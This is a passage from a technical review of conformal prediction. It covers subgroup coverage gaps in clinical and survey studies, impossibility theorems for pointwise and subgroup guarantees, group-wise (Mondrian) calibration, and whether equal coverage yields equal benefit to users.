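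| CDR-SB above 4 | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 2.1× |
| MMSE below 24 | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% | 1.6× |
| Aged 80 and over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 1.4× |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 1.0× |
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 1.0× |

Widths are relative to a population band calibrated on pooled data.

### What the audit's failure counts mean

Zhong, Wang and colleagues report that population-level bands fell short for 44% of high-risk groups, and separate group bands for 71%. In their abstract, however, they write that population-level bands fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 tests, or 84%. In the body they attribute the same 57 failures to "a standard recipe", and their first examples are failures of separate bands. The 57 may include every test in which either method failed, which would reconcile the figures. In any case, 84% is clearly not the failure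 rate of population-level bands, so 44% is the figure to quote for them.

The failures of the separate bands also depend on how the researchers handled small groups. Where a group had too few calibration examples for a finite threshold, they used its largest observed score instead of an infinite band, which they considered useless to a doctor. With n examples, this gives coverage of n/(n+1), which is below the target. So the 55.6% coverage for people with two copies of APOE4 does not contradict the guarantee for group-wise calibration. The standard procedure would have returned an infinite band for such small groups, and the doctor would at least have known the data were insufficient.

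The clinical groups in the table are small, with between 40 and 55 test visits each, and the audit counts any shortfall of more than one point as a failure. For patients with an MMSE below 24, the population band covered 40 of 45 visits, which counts as a failure even though it is only half a visit short of 90%. For patients with a CDR-SB above 4, it covered 33 of 40. If true coverage were 90% and the visits were independent, a result at least this poor would occur about 10% of the time. Several visits can come from one patient, so the real uncertainty is larger.

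The pattern across groups is stronger evidence than any single row, but the groups overlap. Diagnosis, CDR-SB and MMSE all measure how advanced the disease is, so many of the same patients appear in all three. The average of 6.1 points also includes results that are not in the table. For the flow model on ADNI, the average shortfall over the five clinical and genetic groups was 2.8 points at the 90% target and 1.3 at the 95% target, so the shortfalls must have been larger for the latent ODE, for OASIS-3, or for both.

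I think the audit shows that patients with advanced disease get lower coverage than the average. It does not measure the gap precisely for any one group.

### Repairing the bands

The repair leaves the forecaster unchanged and recalculates only the thresholds. It has three steps:

1. Give each group its own threshold, so that a group with larger errors gets a wider band.
2. Pool calibration scores across the folds, scoring each patient with a model that did not train on that patient. In ADNI, this raises the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast date from about 17 to about 78.
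3. If a group's threshold is still lower than the population threshold, use the population threshold instead.

The floor in step 3 can only widen a band. It doesn't change the bands for groups with heavy tails, because their own thresholds are already higher. It protects groups with so few scores that their threshold may be too low by chance.

Pooling data and setting separate thresholds address different problems, as the researchers showed by applying each step alone. Pooling with one threshold for everyone lowered coverage from 88.9% to 86.2% for APOE4 carriers and from 82.5% to 75.0% for patients with a CDR-SB above 4. As the theory predicts, more data did not close the gap. Separate thresholds without pooling raised coverage to 91.6% for APOE4 carriers, who are numerous, but lowered it to 77.5% for the small CDR-SB group. With both steps, coverage was 90.8% for APOE4 carriers and 90.0%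 for the CDR-SB group.

Across the 17 combinations of cohort and attribute, the full repair raised coverage by an average of 4.3 points compared with population bands. It met the audit's standard for 91% of high-risk groups, but its median width was 1.2 times that of the pooled population band. For patients with a CDR-SB above 4, the band was 2.1 times as wide, which may leave a doctor with little useful information about the patients for whom the forecast matters most.

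Pooling also weakens the formal guarantee to 1 − 2α, minus a term that shrinks as the number of folds grows. For a 90% target, that is less than 80%, although Zhong, Wang and colleagues write that the repair preserves the average guarantee. Coverage near 90% is therefore an experimental result that a hospital could not treat as a guarantee.

The repair works least well where two risks combine. For APOE4 carriers with a CDR-SB above 4 in ADNI, population bands had 64% coverage at the 90% target. The repair raised this to 86% using about 12 calibration visits, barely enough to set a separate 90% threshold for this group.

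### The Pew survey study

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about separate thresholds. They used a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 4,591 US adults rated the expected impact of AI on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. They predicted each person's answer from up to 66 other survey items. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits, each with 1,834 people for training, 1,383 for calibration and 1,374 for testing.

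The best model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. With a 90% target, its average coverage was 90.5%. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage averaged 13.5 percentage points, though most of that gap may be noise.

Rafe and Das measured the gap within each split and then averaged the 100 gaps. The smallest group had only about 31 people in each test set, so its measured coverage varied by more than 5 points from chance alone. Even if every group had true coverage of exactly 90%, test groups of these sizes would produce an average gap of roughly 12 points. They report a gap of 11.5 points without survey weights and 13.5 with them, and they interpret the increase as evidence that unweighted analysis understates disparities. But unequal weights also make each group's measured coverage noisier, which would widen the gap even if no disparity existed.

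Averaging each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups gives a smaller range, from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people of Asian or other race with some college education. Even the lowest figure is uncertain, because it comes from the same 151 people in every split. Its standard error is at least 2.4 points, and it is 3.3 points below the 90% target. The study is consistent with modest differences between groups, but it is weak evidence for any particular difference.

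Separate thresholds had mixed effects:

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Partly shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap within a split | 13.5 points | 14.7 points | 13.3 points |
| Lowest group average | 86.7% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Highest group average | 92.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Average answers per set, out of 5 | 3.24 | 3.28 | 3.25 |

Rafe and Das emphasize the first row and conclude that separate thresholds are not a dependable remedy. The group averages are more favourable, since with separate thresholds the lowest rose by 3 points and the range narrowed from 5.6 points to 3.8. This agrees with the theory, which describes average results over calibration sets.

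Their practical warning still has merit, because a user calibrates only once. Separate thresholds replace a consistent shortfall in coverage with a random error that is largest for the smallest groups. The common threshold is computed from 1,383 people, so luck in the calibration draw moves overall coverage by less than one point. The threshold for Black college graduates is computed from about 45, and luck moves their coverage by about 4 points. With separate thresholds, prediction sets for Black college graduates also grew by 0.44 answers on average, compared with 0.04 overall.

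Each partly shared threshold is a weighted average of the group's own threshold and the common one. The group's own threshold has a weight of n/(n+50), where n is the group's number of calibration examples, so the weight is 0.47 for a group of 45 and 0.88 for a group of 355. This kept most of the improvement for the group with the lowest coverage, with a third of the increase in set size, but it has no formal guarantee.

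### Where gaps are small or absent

Coverage gaps depend on the quantity being predicted as well as on the group. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (Felizzi, 2026) used the same people and the same type of model to predict several blood measurements from physical activity and lifestyle. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, coverage was at least 90% in every sex and racial group. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, coverage was 72% for Mexican American participants and at least 87% for every other group.

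Mexican Americans made up about 57 of the 276 people in the test set, or a fifth, but accounted for about half of the misses. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample, but Felizzi used a single random split, so the size of the gap remains uncertain. By contrast, coverage for triglycerides, a type of blood fat, was low in every group because average coverage was only 82%, and separate thresholds are not designed to fix that.

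In the Alzheimer's audit, population bands for men and for non-White patients in ADNI met both targets. A stricter target reduced the shortfalls. With the flow model on ADNI, five of the nine high-risk groups fell more than one percentage point short of the 90% target, but only one fell that far short of the 95% target. This is consistent with the limit, since halving α halves the largest possible shortfall for any group whose share exceeds α.

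Broad groups tend to show smaller gaps. When Rafe and Das grouped people by education alone, the gap within a split fell from 13.5 points to 2.7. Less sampling noise accounts for part of the drop, and broad groups can also hide differences between the smaller groups inside them. A 90% average would still have allowed a much larger gap. College graduates, the smallest of the three education groups, made up a quarter of the sample, so their coverage could have been as low as 59%.

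## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every input or every subgroup?

When inputs are continuous, almost every future input is absent from a finite sample, so the sample contains no direct evidence about it. A method that guarantees coverage at every input, without assumptions about the data, must therefore allow for any answer, as Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved. A method can guarantee coverage for every subgroup above a minimum size, but its prediction sets must be about as large as those from ordinary conformal prediction at a much stricter target level. To get smaller sets, the user has to limit the family of subgroups or make assumptions about the data.

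### Every input

A method has distribution-free pointwise coverage if it reaches the target level at almost every input x, whatever the distribution of the data. This coverage probability is taken over the n labelled examples the method learns from and the true answer at x. Work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that when the answer is a number, any such method, conformal or not, returns sets of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

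Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that also works for classifiers. Let P be any distribution with continuous inputs, x any input, and y any answer, even an absurd one.

1. Build a second distribution, P′. With probability 1−ε it produces an ordinary example from P, and with probability ε it produces the pair (x, y).
2. Under P′, the input x has a positive probability. An ordinary draw from P almost never lands exactly on x, so whenever x occurs under P′, its true answer is y.
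3. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including P′. When the n examples come from P′, the set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1−α.
4. The n examples all come from P unless at least one of them is the inserted pair, which has a probability of at most nε. So when the examples come from P, the set at x contains y with probability at least 1−α−nε.
5. This holds for every ε above zero, however small, so the probability is at least 1−α.

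With 1,000 examples and an ε of one in a billion, the chance that the sample includes the inserted pair is at most one in a million. The two distributions then produce practically the same samples, so the method returns practically the same sets. If the method forecasts tomorrow's temperature with a 90% target, its set must include 5,000°C with probability at least 90%.

For a classifier with K classes, the expected size of the set is the sum of the probabilities that it includes each class. Each probability is at least 1−α, so the expected size is at least (1−α)K. At a 90% target, the tissue classifier would have to return at least 8.1 of its nine types on average, and a classifier with 1,000 classes at least 900. When the answer is a number, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α.

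A method that ignores the data does just as well. It returns all K possible answers with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise, so its pointwise coverage is exactly 1−α and its expected set size is (1−α)K.

The bound applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including very simple ones. A method that guarantees coverage for every input cannot return small sets when the data are smooth and large ones only when they contain sudden jumps, because a smooth distribution and the same distribution with a rare spike at x are almost impossible to tell apart using a sample.

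### Every subgroup above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement. For every distribution, coverage must be at least 1−α in every subgroup that contains at least a fraction δ of the inputs. Setting δ = 1 gives average coverage, and as δ approaches zero the requirement becomes pointwise coverage. A doctor who chooses α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 accepts coverage below 95% only in groups that make up less than a tenth of patients.

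Average coverage of 1−αδ is enough to meet this requirement. A group's miscoverage is at most the average miscoverage divided by the group's share, as in the earlier limit α/π. A group with a share of at least δ therefore has miscoverage of at most αδ/δ = α, so an engineer can run ordinary split conformal prediction with αδ in place of α.

The cost depends on the noise. Suppose that a model predicts the mean correctly and its errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ at every input. For 95% coverage in every protected group, the figures are:

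| Smallest protected group | Average coverage needed | Interval | Width relative to the first row | Fewest calibration examples for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | ±1.96σ | 1 | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | ±2.81σ | 1.43 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | ±3.48σ | 1.78 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | ±4.06σ | 2.07 | 19,999 |

Gaussian noise is a favourable case because large errors are rare. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, protecting groups of 0.1% requires intervals 3.3 times as wide as ordinary ones.

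In the Gaussian example, the ordinary interval of ±1.96σ already has 95% coverage at every input, and therefore in every subgroup. The extra width is needed only because the guarantee must also hold for distributions in which the noise is larger for some group, and a sample cannot rule all of these out.

### Why nothing does much better

The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that this reduction is close to the best possible. Let L(1−t) be the shortest average length of a prediction set with average coverage 1−t, for someone who knows the distribution exactly. When inputs are continuous, any method that covers every subgroup with a share of at least δ has an expected length of at least

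the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1−α)/(1−cα) · L(1−cαδ).

At c = 1 this expression is L(1−αδ), the best length available through the reduction. Smaller values of c correspond to a randomized variant, which computes sets at the even stricter level 1−cαδ but returns the empty set in a small fraction of cases. The minimum is at c = 1 for every row of the table above, so no method with this guarantee can have shorter intervals on average than those listed.

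The theorem compares methods with an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution. Split conformal prediction approaches that ideal when the model and the score are accurate. When the model is poor, the reduction gives longer sets, and the theorem does not rule out a better method.

The proof depends on a lemma that seems to extend the guarantee only slightly. If a method has the guaranteed coverage on every group of inputs whose probability is at least δ, it must also have that coverage on every set B of input–answer pairs whose probability is at least δ. The answers can define B. For example, B could be the patients whose blood pressure turns out to change by an extreme amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the lemma roughly as follows.

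1. Draw a very long list of M examples from P and treat the list as a population. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it holds for random draws from this list.
2. Inputs are continuous, so no two examples on the list have the same input. The inputs of the examples in B therefore form a group that contains those examples and no others.
3. If B has a probability above δ, this group almost certainly makes up at least a share δ of the list. The method must cover it at a rate of at least 1−α.
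4. Drawing n+1 examples from the list gives the same results as drawing them from P unless one example comes up twice, which has a probability of at most n(n+1)/(2M). As M grows, the difference vanishes.

Now let B contain the most extreme answers, which for Gaussian noise and δ = 0.1 are those more than 1.645σ from the mean. An interval of ±1.96σ misses half of them, but under the lemma it may miss only 5%. Missing 5% of the most extreme 10% means missing 0.5% of all answers, which requires an interval of ±2.81σ. For sets that vary from sample to sample, the full proof uses the pairs that the set is least likely to contain.

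This result depends on groups that nobody would define in practice, because they consist of inputs whose answers happen to be extreme. Barber and colleagues observe that a patient wants accurate predictions for similar patients and has little interest in arbitrary collections of dissimilar ones. This suggests limiting the guarantee to a family of sensible groups.

### Limiting the family of groups

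The user might choose the family of all balls in the input space, where each ball contains the patients within some distance of a given patient. The guarantee then covers every ball with a share of at least δ. If the groups do not overlap, group-wise calibration is enough. For any other family, Barber and colleagues modify split conformal prediction. With n calibration examples, their procedure is:

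1. Keep every group that contains at least δn(1 − √(2 log n/(δn))) calibration examples. The whole population always counts as one of the groups.
2. For each group kept, compute a threshold from its own scores, at the slightly stricter level 1−α+1/n.
3. For a new input, use the largest threshold among the kept groups that contain it.

With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the first step keeps groups with at least 63 examples. A group with a 10% share has 100 on average, so the first step rarely drops it by chance. The prediction set can miss the true answer in such a group only if the first step dropped the group, which has probability at most 1/n, or if the new score exceeds the group's own threshold, which has probability at most α − 1/n. The probability of a miss is therefore at most α.

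The guarantee holds for any family of groups, but a richer family leads to larger thresholds. If the family contains every possible group, then for any new input, one group consists of that input and the calibration examples with the highest 10% of scores. The 95th percentile within that tenth is the 99.5th percentile of all scores, so the procedure gives sets at least as large as those from the αδ reduction.

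The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a family of groups is. A family shatters a set of points if, for every selection of the points, some group contains the selected points and none of the others. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can shatter. For example, the groups "everyone older than t", for every age t, have VC dimension 1, because they can include or exclude any one person but cannot include a 30-year-old while excluding a 50-year-old. On a plot of two measurements, the groups on one side of a straight line can shatter three points but not four. With d measurements, these groups are called half-spaces and have VC dimension d+1, as do balls. The family of all groups can shatter any number of points.

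Barber and colleagues prove a result for simple families and another for rich ones:

- **Simple families.** If the VC dimension is at most a constant times δn/log²n, the procedure almost always returns nearly the same sets as it would if the user knew the true score distribution of every group. If the noise is also the same at every input and the model converges to the true mean, the intervals approach the shortest possible ones, which are ±1.96σ in the Gaussian example.
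- **Rich families.** If the family shatters almost every set of 2n+2 points, no method can do better than the lower bound for all groups. Here n counts all the labelled examples that the method uses.

The condition for rich families uses the almost-everywhere VC dimension, which requires the family to shatter almost all sets of a given size, rather than just one as in the ordinary VC dimension. The two dimensions are equal for balls and half-spaces. The number 2n+2 comes from the proof, which draws n+1 examples inside B and n+1 outside it and needs a group that separates them exactly.

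With 10,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, δn/log²n is about 12. Balls defined on ten measurements have VC dimension 11, which is near that limit, although the theorem does not give the constant. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If we treat these values as continuous, the negative result applies to half-spaces in pixel space for any method that uses up to about 75,000 labelled examples. Groups based on a few summary features, such as the patient's age and the brightness of the image, avoid this problem.

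The two results leave open what is possible in the wide gap between δn/log²n and 2n+2. The negative result also assumes that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For independent draws, Barber and colleagues can prove the negative result only when the dimension is far above n². Computation is another obstacle, because a family such as all balls contains infinitely many groups, and they leave open how to find the largest threshold efficiently.

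### A scale from average to worst case

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a different compromise. They keep the goal of good coverage across all inputs but control how much miscoverage varies. Let m(x) be the miscoverage at input x. For a chosen number k, L^k coverage requires

(average of m(X)^k)^(1/k) ≤ α.

With k = 1 this is average coverage. A larger k gives more weight to inputs with high miscoverage, and as k increases without limit, the requirement approaches m(x) ≤ α at every input. Inside a group with share π, miscoverage can be at most α/π^(1/k), which for k = 1 is the limit α/π that average coverage provides. With a 90% target, the lowest coverage that each k permits is:

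| k | Group with a 5% share | Group with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 75% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% |
| Infinite | 90% | 90% |

For k of 2 or more, this requirement is hard to meet with continuous inputs. Estimating the square of the miscoverage at x takes two independent answers at the same x, and ordinary data contain at most one. Lee and Ren therefore replace m(x) with a smoothed version, such as a weighted average of miscoverage around a chosen centre, in which nearby inputs count more. Two different examples near the centre can then take the place of two answers at one input. For k = 2, the procedure is:

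1. Pair up the calibration examples and draw a random centre for each pair.
2. For a given threshold, find the pairs in which both examples are misses. Weight each pair by how close its two examples are to the centre.
3. Choose the smallest threshold for which the weighted share of double misses, plus a small correction, is at most α².

This works because the two examples are independent, so the probability of missing both around a centre is the square of the local miscoverage. The guarantee holds for any sample size and distribution, with weights that the method normalizes using separate training data.

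The guarantee applies to smoothed miscoverage, so the limits in the table hold for groups of centres. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the probability that smoothed miscoverage reaches 20% is at most 25%, compared with 50% for k = 1. Smoothing can hide very low coverage in a small group of inputs, so Lee and Ren's interpretation, that coverage is at least 80% for the particular test input with a probability of at least 75%, is too strong.

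The method also applies one threshold to every input, so it can raise coverage in a difficult region only by enlarging the prediction sets everywhere. Lee and Ren used an 80% coverage target on simulated data whose noise had a standard deviation of 1 for 80% of inputs and 5 for the rest. When the score was the plain error, split conformal prediction had high miscoverage for some inputs, and the new method reduced it by widening the intervals.

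In a simplified calculation that assumes the model predicts the mean exactly, the ordinary threshold would give 93% coverage in the quiet region and 28% in the noisy one. Meeting the unsmoothed L² requirement would raise coverage in the noisy region to 55%, still well below the target, and would make every interval 2.1 times as wide. In the simulation, a score that adapted to the local noise was more effective. With it, both methods had low miscoverage throughout and returned similar sets.

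Larger values of k need far more data to produce sets of practical width, so Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most uses. They also argue informally that, with unlimited data and a very large k, their method could approach worst-case control over a whole family of smoothed averages. They contrast this with the guarantee for every subgroup, which they describe in one passage as forcing infinite width. But the theorem of Barber and colleagues forces only the width that corresponds to 1−αδ, and it is pointwise coverage that requires infinite width.

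### What the theorems leave open

Both impossibility theorems assume continuous inputs. If the input takes only a few values, such as combinations of sex and age band, a separate threshold for each value gives pointwise coverage. A value that does not occur in the calibration set gets an infinite threshold.

Digital inputs are technically discrete, but this helps only if the same values recur. Suppose that one exact image has probability 10⁻¹² and the hospital has 1,000 labelled examples. We can repeat the proof for pointwise coverage with ε = 10⁻⁸. Under P′, almost every occurrence of that image is the inserted pair, yet the sample almost never includes that pair. With a 90% target, the set for that image must still contain each tissue type with probability above 89.99%.

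Assuming smoothness is another way to avoid the limits set by the theorems. If the distribution of answers changes gradually with the input, examples near x provide evidence about x. Barber and colleagues cite research, including work by Lei and Wasserman, that estimates the local distribution from smaller and smaller neighbourhoods as the dataset grows. Pointwise coverage then approaches the target. The hospital would have to assume smoothness, because no sample can rule out the spike used in the proof. The coverage at any particular sample size would also remain uncertain, because the result holds only in the limit.

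A method can still achieve good coverage at most inputs without guaranteeing it. In a simulation with ten input features and 2,000 calibration examples, Lee and Ren's method kept the unsmoothed L² miscoverage close to the target, although their theorem covers only the smoothed version. The simulated data varied smoothly, so the result may not hold for data with sharp local changes.

Barber and colleagues also suggest, but leave open, that the size of the smallest protected group could depend on the distribution of the data. The group would be small for well-behaved distributions and could grow to the whole population for the most difficult ones, where only average coverage would be guaranteed.

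## What can be guaranteed for subgroups named in advance?

Conformal prediction can guarantee the target coverage in every group, for any model and any distribution, if the groups do not overlap and the user fixes them before looking at the calibration data. The method, called group-wise calibration or Mondrian conformal prediction, needs more labelled data because each group needs its own calibration examples. Equal coverage can also require much larger prediction sets for some groups than for others, and in one experiment this made the sets less equally helpful to the people using them.

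### The procedure

Let g be a rule that assigns each input to exactly one group, such as the make of scanner that produced an image. Group-wise calibration changes only how split conformal prediction sets its threshold.

1. Fix the model, the score and the rule g.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration example, and separate the scores by group.
3. In a group with m calibration examples, take the ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the group's threshold. If that rank is higher than m, set the threshold at infinity.
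4. For a new input, find its group and keep every answer whose score is no higher than that group's threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 599 calibration images from one make of scanner and 99 from another. For a 90% target, the thresholds are the 540th smallest score of the first make and the 90th smallest of the second.

Separate thresholds need not make the sets larger on average. In the earlier example of a forecaster whose errors were twice as large for 5% of inputs, the common threshold was 1.72. With plenty of data, group-wise calibration sets thresholds of 1.64 for the majority and 3.29 for the minority, and both groups get 90% coverage. The average threshold is then 1.73, almost the same as the common one.

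### Why the guarantee holds

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee by fixing which examples belong to the group. They place the n calibration examples and the new example in a row, and suppose that the new example is in the group.

1. Let I be the list of positions in the row that hold members of the group.
2. Shuffle the examples at those positions among themselves and leave the others alone. The same positions still hold members, so I does not change. Because the examples are exchangeable, the joint distribution does not change either.
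3. The scores at the positions in I are therefore exchangeable among themselves, even once we know I.
4. If I contains m calibration examples, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m+1 within the group. The probability that it is no higher than the group's threshold is at least 1−α, as in the proof for average coverage.
5. This is true for every possible list I, so it is true on average over all of them.

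If no two scores are equal, coverage in the group is also at most 1−α + 1/(m+1).

The argument requires exchangeability only within each group. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states its version of the theorem under this weaker condition. A hospital can therefore collect extra labels from a rare group without invalidating that group's threshold, as long as the extra cases resemble the group's future cases. Health surveys already sample this way. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) describes a US survey that oversamples minority groups but gives people within one demographic group roughly equal chances of selection. A single threshold computed from such a sample would be calibrated to a mix of groups that differs from the population's.

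### Groups must be fixed before calibration

The proof fails if the calibration scores influence the choice of groups. As an extreme case, suppose scores are unrelated to inputs, and an engineer takes the 99 lowest-scoring of 999 calibration examples and defines a group made up of small regions around their inputs. The group's 90% threshold is its 90th smallest score, which is also the 90th smallest of all 999. A new input in the group has the same score distribution as any other input, so coverage in the group is 90/1000, or 9%.

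It is easy to make this mistake in less obvious ways, such as trying several age cut-offs on the calibration data and keeping the one that gives the smallest sets. The engineer can safely choose groups using the training data, older records or a separate portion of the labelled data.

The system must also know which group each new input belongs to. This can be a legal problem when the groups are defined by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, because some laws forbid decision makers from using it.

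### The price in labelled examples

The threshold for a group is finite only if ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ ≤ m, which requires m ≥ ⌈1/α⌉−1. At this minimum size, the threshold is the group's highest score. Under the Beta law, coverage on future members then falls below a given level c with probability c^m.

| Target | Fewest examples in the group | Chance that coverage is below the target | Chance that miscoverage is more than double α |
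|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 38.7% | 13.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 37.7% | 13.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 37.0% | 13.5% |

With 19 calibration examples from a group and a 95% target, the group's coverage is below 90% in about 13.5% (0.9¹⁹) of calibration draws. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that a group's coverage is at least 95% needs at least 59 examples from that group.

Even the minimum of 19 examples from a rare group requires a large random sample. If the group makes up 1% of inputs, 1,900 labelled examples contain 19 of its members on average, but often fewer. The hospital would need about 2,700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least 19.

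### What to do with a small group

Suppose that a group has 10 calibration examples and the target is 95%, so the standard procedure returns every answer. The main alternatives compare as follows:

| Threshold for the group | Coverage guaranteed in the group | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | The sets are useless as predictions |
| The group's highest score | 10/11, or 90.9% | Coverage can miss the target |
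| One threshold shared with a group that has 40 examples | 95% for the merged group, but possibly only 75% for this one | The average can hide poor coverage in the smaller group |
| The higher of the group's highest score and the overall threshold | 90.9% | Sets are larger than necessary if the group is easy to predict |

Capping the threshold at the highest score, as the Alzheimer's audit did, gives coverage of m/(m+1), because the set misses the true answer only if the new score is the highest of the m+1. The guarantee is valid if the hospital states it as 90.9% rather than 95%. This figure is still an average over calibration draws, and coverage is below 80% in about 11% of them.

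The small group makes up a fifth of the merged group, so under the earlier limit α/π its miscoverage can be as high as 0.05/0.2, or 25%. Merging works best when the two groups have similar scores, but the hospital must judge from other data whether they do.

Taking the higher of the two thresholds helps mainly when the group's scores resemble everyone else's. For such a group with 19 examples, an accurate overall threshold keeps coverage at 95% or more in every draw, and coverage averages 96.8%. But if the group's errors are twice as large, as in the forecasting example, the overall threshold for a 95% target covers only about 70% of its members. The group's own highest score is then almost always the higher threshold, so the chance of coverage below 90% remains 13.5%.

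None of these thresholds gives a small group both the target coverage and informative sets without further assumptions, but collecting more labels from the group does.

### Crossing attributes

The number of groups grows quickly when the user combines attributes. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four makes of scanner define 240 groups. At a 95% target, each group needs at least 19 calibration examples, so the total is at least 4,560 even if every group is equally common. With 19 examples in each, about 32 groups would have coverage below 90% after a typical calibration. In practice some combinations are very rare. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample would need about 27,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including 19 from that group.

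Broader groups require less data, but coverage can still vary within them. Gao and colleagues predicted people's occupations from short biographies, using separate thresholds for women and men and a 90% coverage target. Among people with the same true occupation, coverage still differed between women and men by up to 16.1 percentage points.

Their method, Tilted Mondrian, reduces such gaps without calibrating every combination separately. On a separate part of the data, it raises the scores of the sex with higher coverage in an occupation, which shrinks its sets, and lowers the scores of the other sex. It then calibrates one threshold per sex on fresh data, so each sex keeps its guarantee. The largest gap fell to 9.0 points, and the average set grew by only 0.012 answers. In a task that predicted occupation from census data, the largest gap between women and men with the same level of education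 fell from 3.7 points to 1.4. In a survey of how people spend their time, the gap was already small and rose from 1.0 point to 1.3.

Tilted Mondrian gives no coverage guarantee for women or men in a particular occupation. Its gains are also limited, because each sex's average coverage across occupations must stay constant. Suppose women have lower coverage than men in an occupation that employs 5% of women, and higher coverage than men in occupations that together employ 50% of women. If no advantaged group may lose more than one percentage point, women in the first occupation can gain at most 10 points. Men there can lose one point, so the gap can close by at most 11 points.

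### Equalized coverage

In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed group-wise calibration as a fairness standard. This standard, called equalized coverage, requires prediction sets to contain the truth equally often in every protected group. They argue that a decision maker should know how uncertain a prediction is, and that the stated uncertainty should be equally reliable for everyone.

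They tested the idea on a US survey of 15,656 people, using 139 features to predict how much each person used medical services. The target was 90%. One version put an interval around a single forecast. The other used quantile regression, which estimates the lower and upper ends of the interval directly and so lets its width vary from person to person. The results, averaged over 40 random splits, were:

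| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Average length, non-white | Average length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, one threshold | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Single forecast, separate thresholds | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile regression, one threshold | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile regression, separate thresholds | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

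Quantile regression nearly equalized coverage with a single threshold, but only separate thresholds guarantee equal coverage. All the models in the table were trained on both groups together. Training a separate model for each group made the intervals longer, so sharing one model and separating only the thresholds was better.

When coverage was equal across groups, the intervals were longer for white people. Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that this difference is itself unfair. They reply that longer intervals for a group reveal that the model's predictions are more uncertain for that group, and that hiding the difference would remove the incentive to collect better data or find better features.

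### Who benefits from the sets?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people use prediction sets to make decisions. They argue that hard-to-predict groups need larger sets to reach equal coverage, and that larger sets help users less in choosing one answer.

They recruited 600 people online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person did one of three tasks:

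- choosing the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with groups defined by the person's apparent age;
- choosing an occupation from a written biography, with groups defined by gender;
- recognizing the emotion in a voice recording, with groups defined by the speaker's gender.

After 20 practice rounds, each participant answered 50 questions, for a total of 30,000 answers. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw sets from one common threshold, and 50 saw sets from a separate threshold for each group. The remaining 50 saw sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. The target coverage was 90% for all the sets.

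The researchers measured benefit by how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for each group, with an adjustment for difficulty. Dividing the benefit of the group that gained most by that of the group that gained least gives a ratio, which is 1 when all groups benefit equally. In each cell below, the first figure is for one threshold and the second for separate thresholds:

| Task | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in average set size (answers) | Ratio of benefits |
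|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefit less equal. For photographs of older people, a common threshold raised the odds of a correct answer by 8% and separate thresholds lowered them by 9%, though neither change was statistically significant. For biographies, separate thresholds increased the benefit for women from 46% to 91% and reduced it for men from 63% to 44%.

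The consistent direction is the best evidence in the study, because the individual ratios are noisy. A ratio of the largest benefit to the smallest cannot be below 1, so chance pushes it upwards. If the answers are split evenly between two genders and about three quarters are correct, chance would produce a ratio of about 1.1 even if the benefits were equal. The ratio of 1.12 for biographies with one threshold is therefore not evidence of unequal benefit, but 1.33 and 1.28 are harder to explain by chance.

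Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing average set size instead of coverage, because unequal benefit was strongly correlated with differences in set size across their experiments. Their biography task produced an exception to this pattern. The non-conformal method gave women and men set sizes that differed by only 0.01, but its ratio of benefits was 1.34, the highest for that task.

### Replies and further evidence

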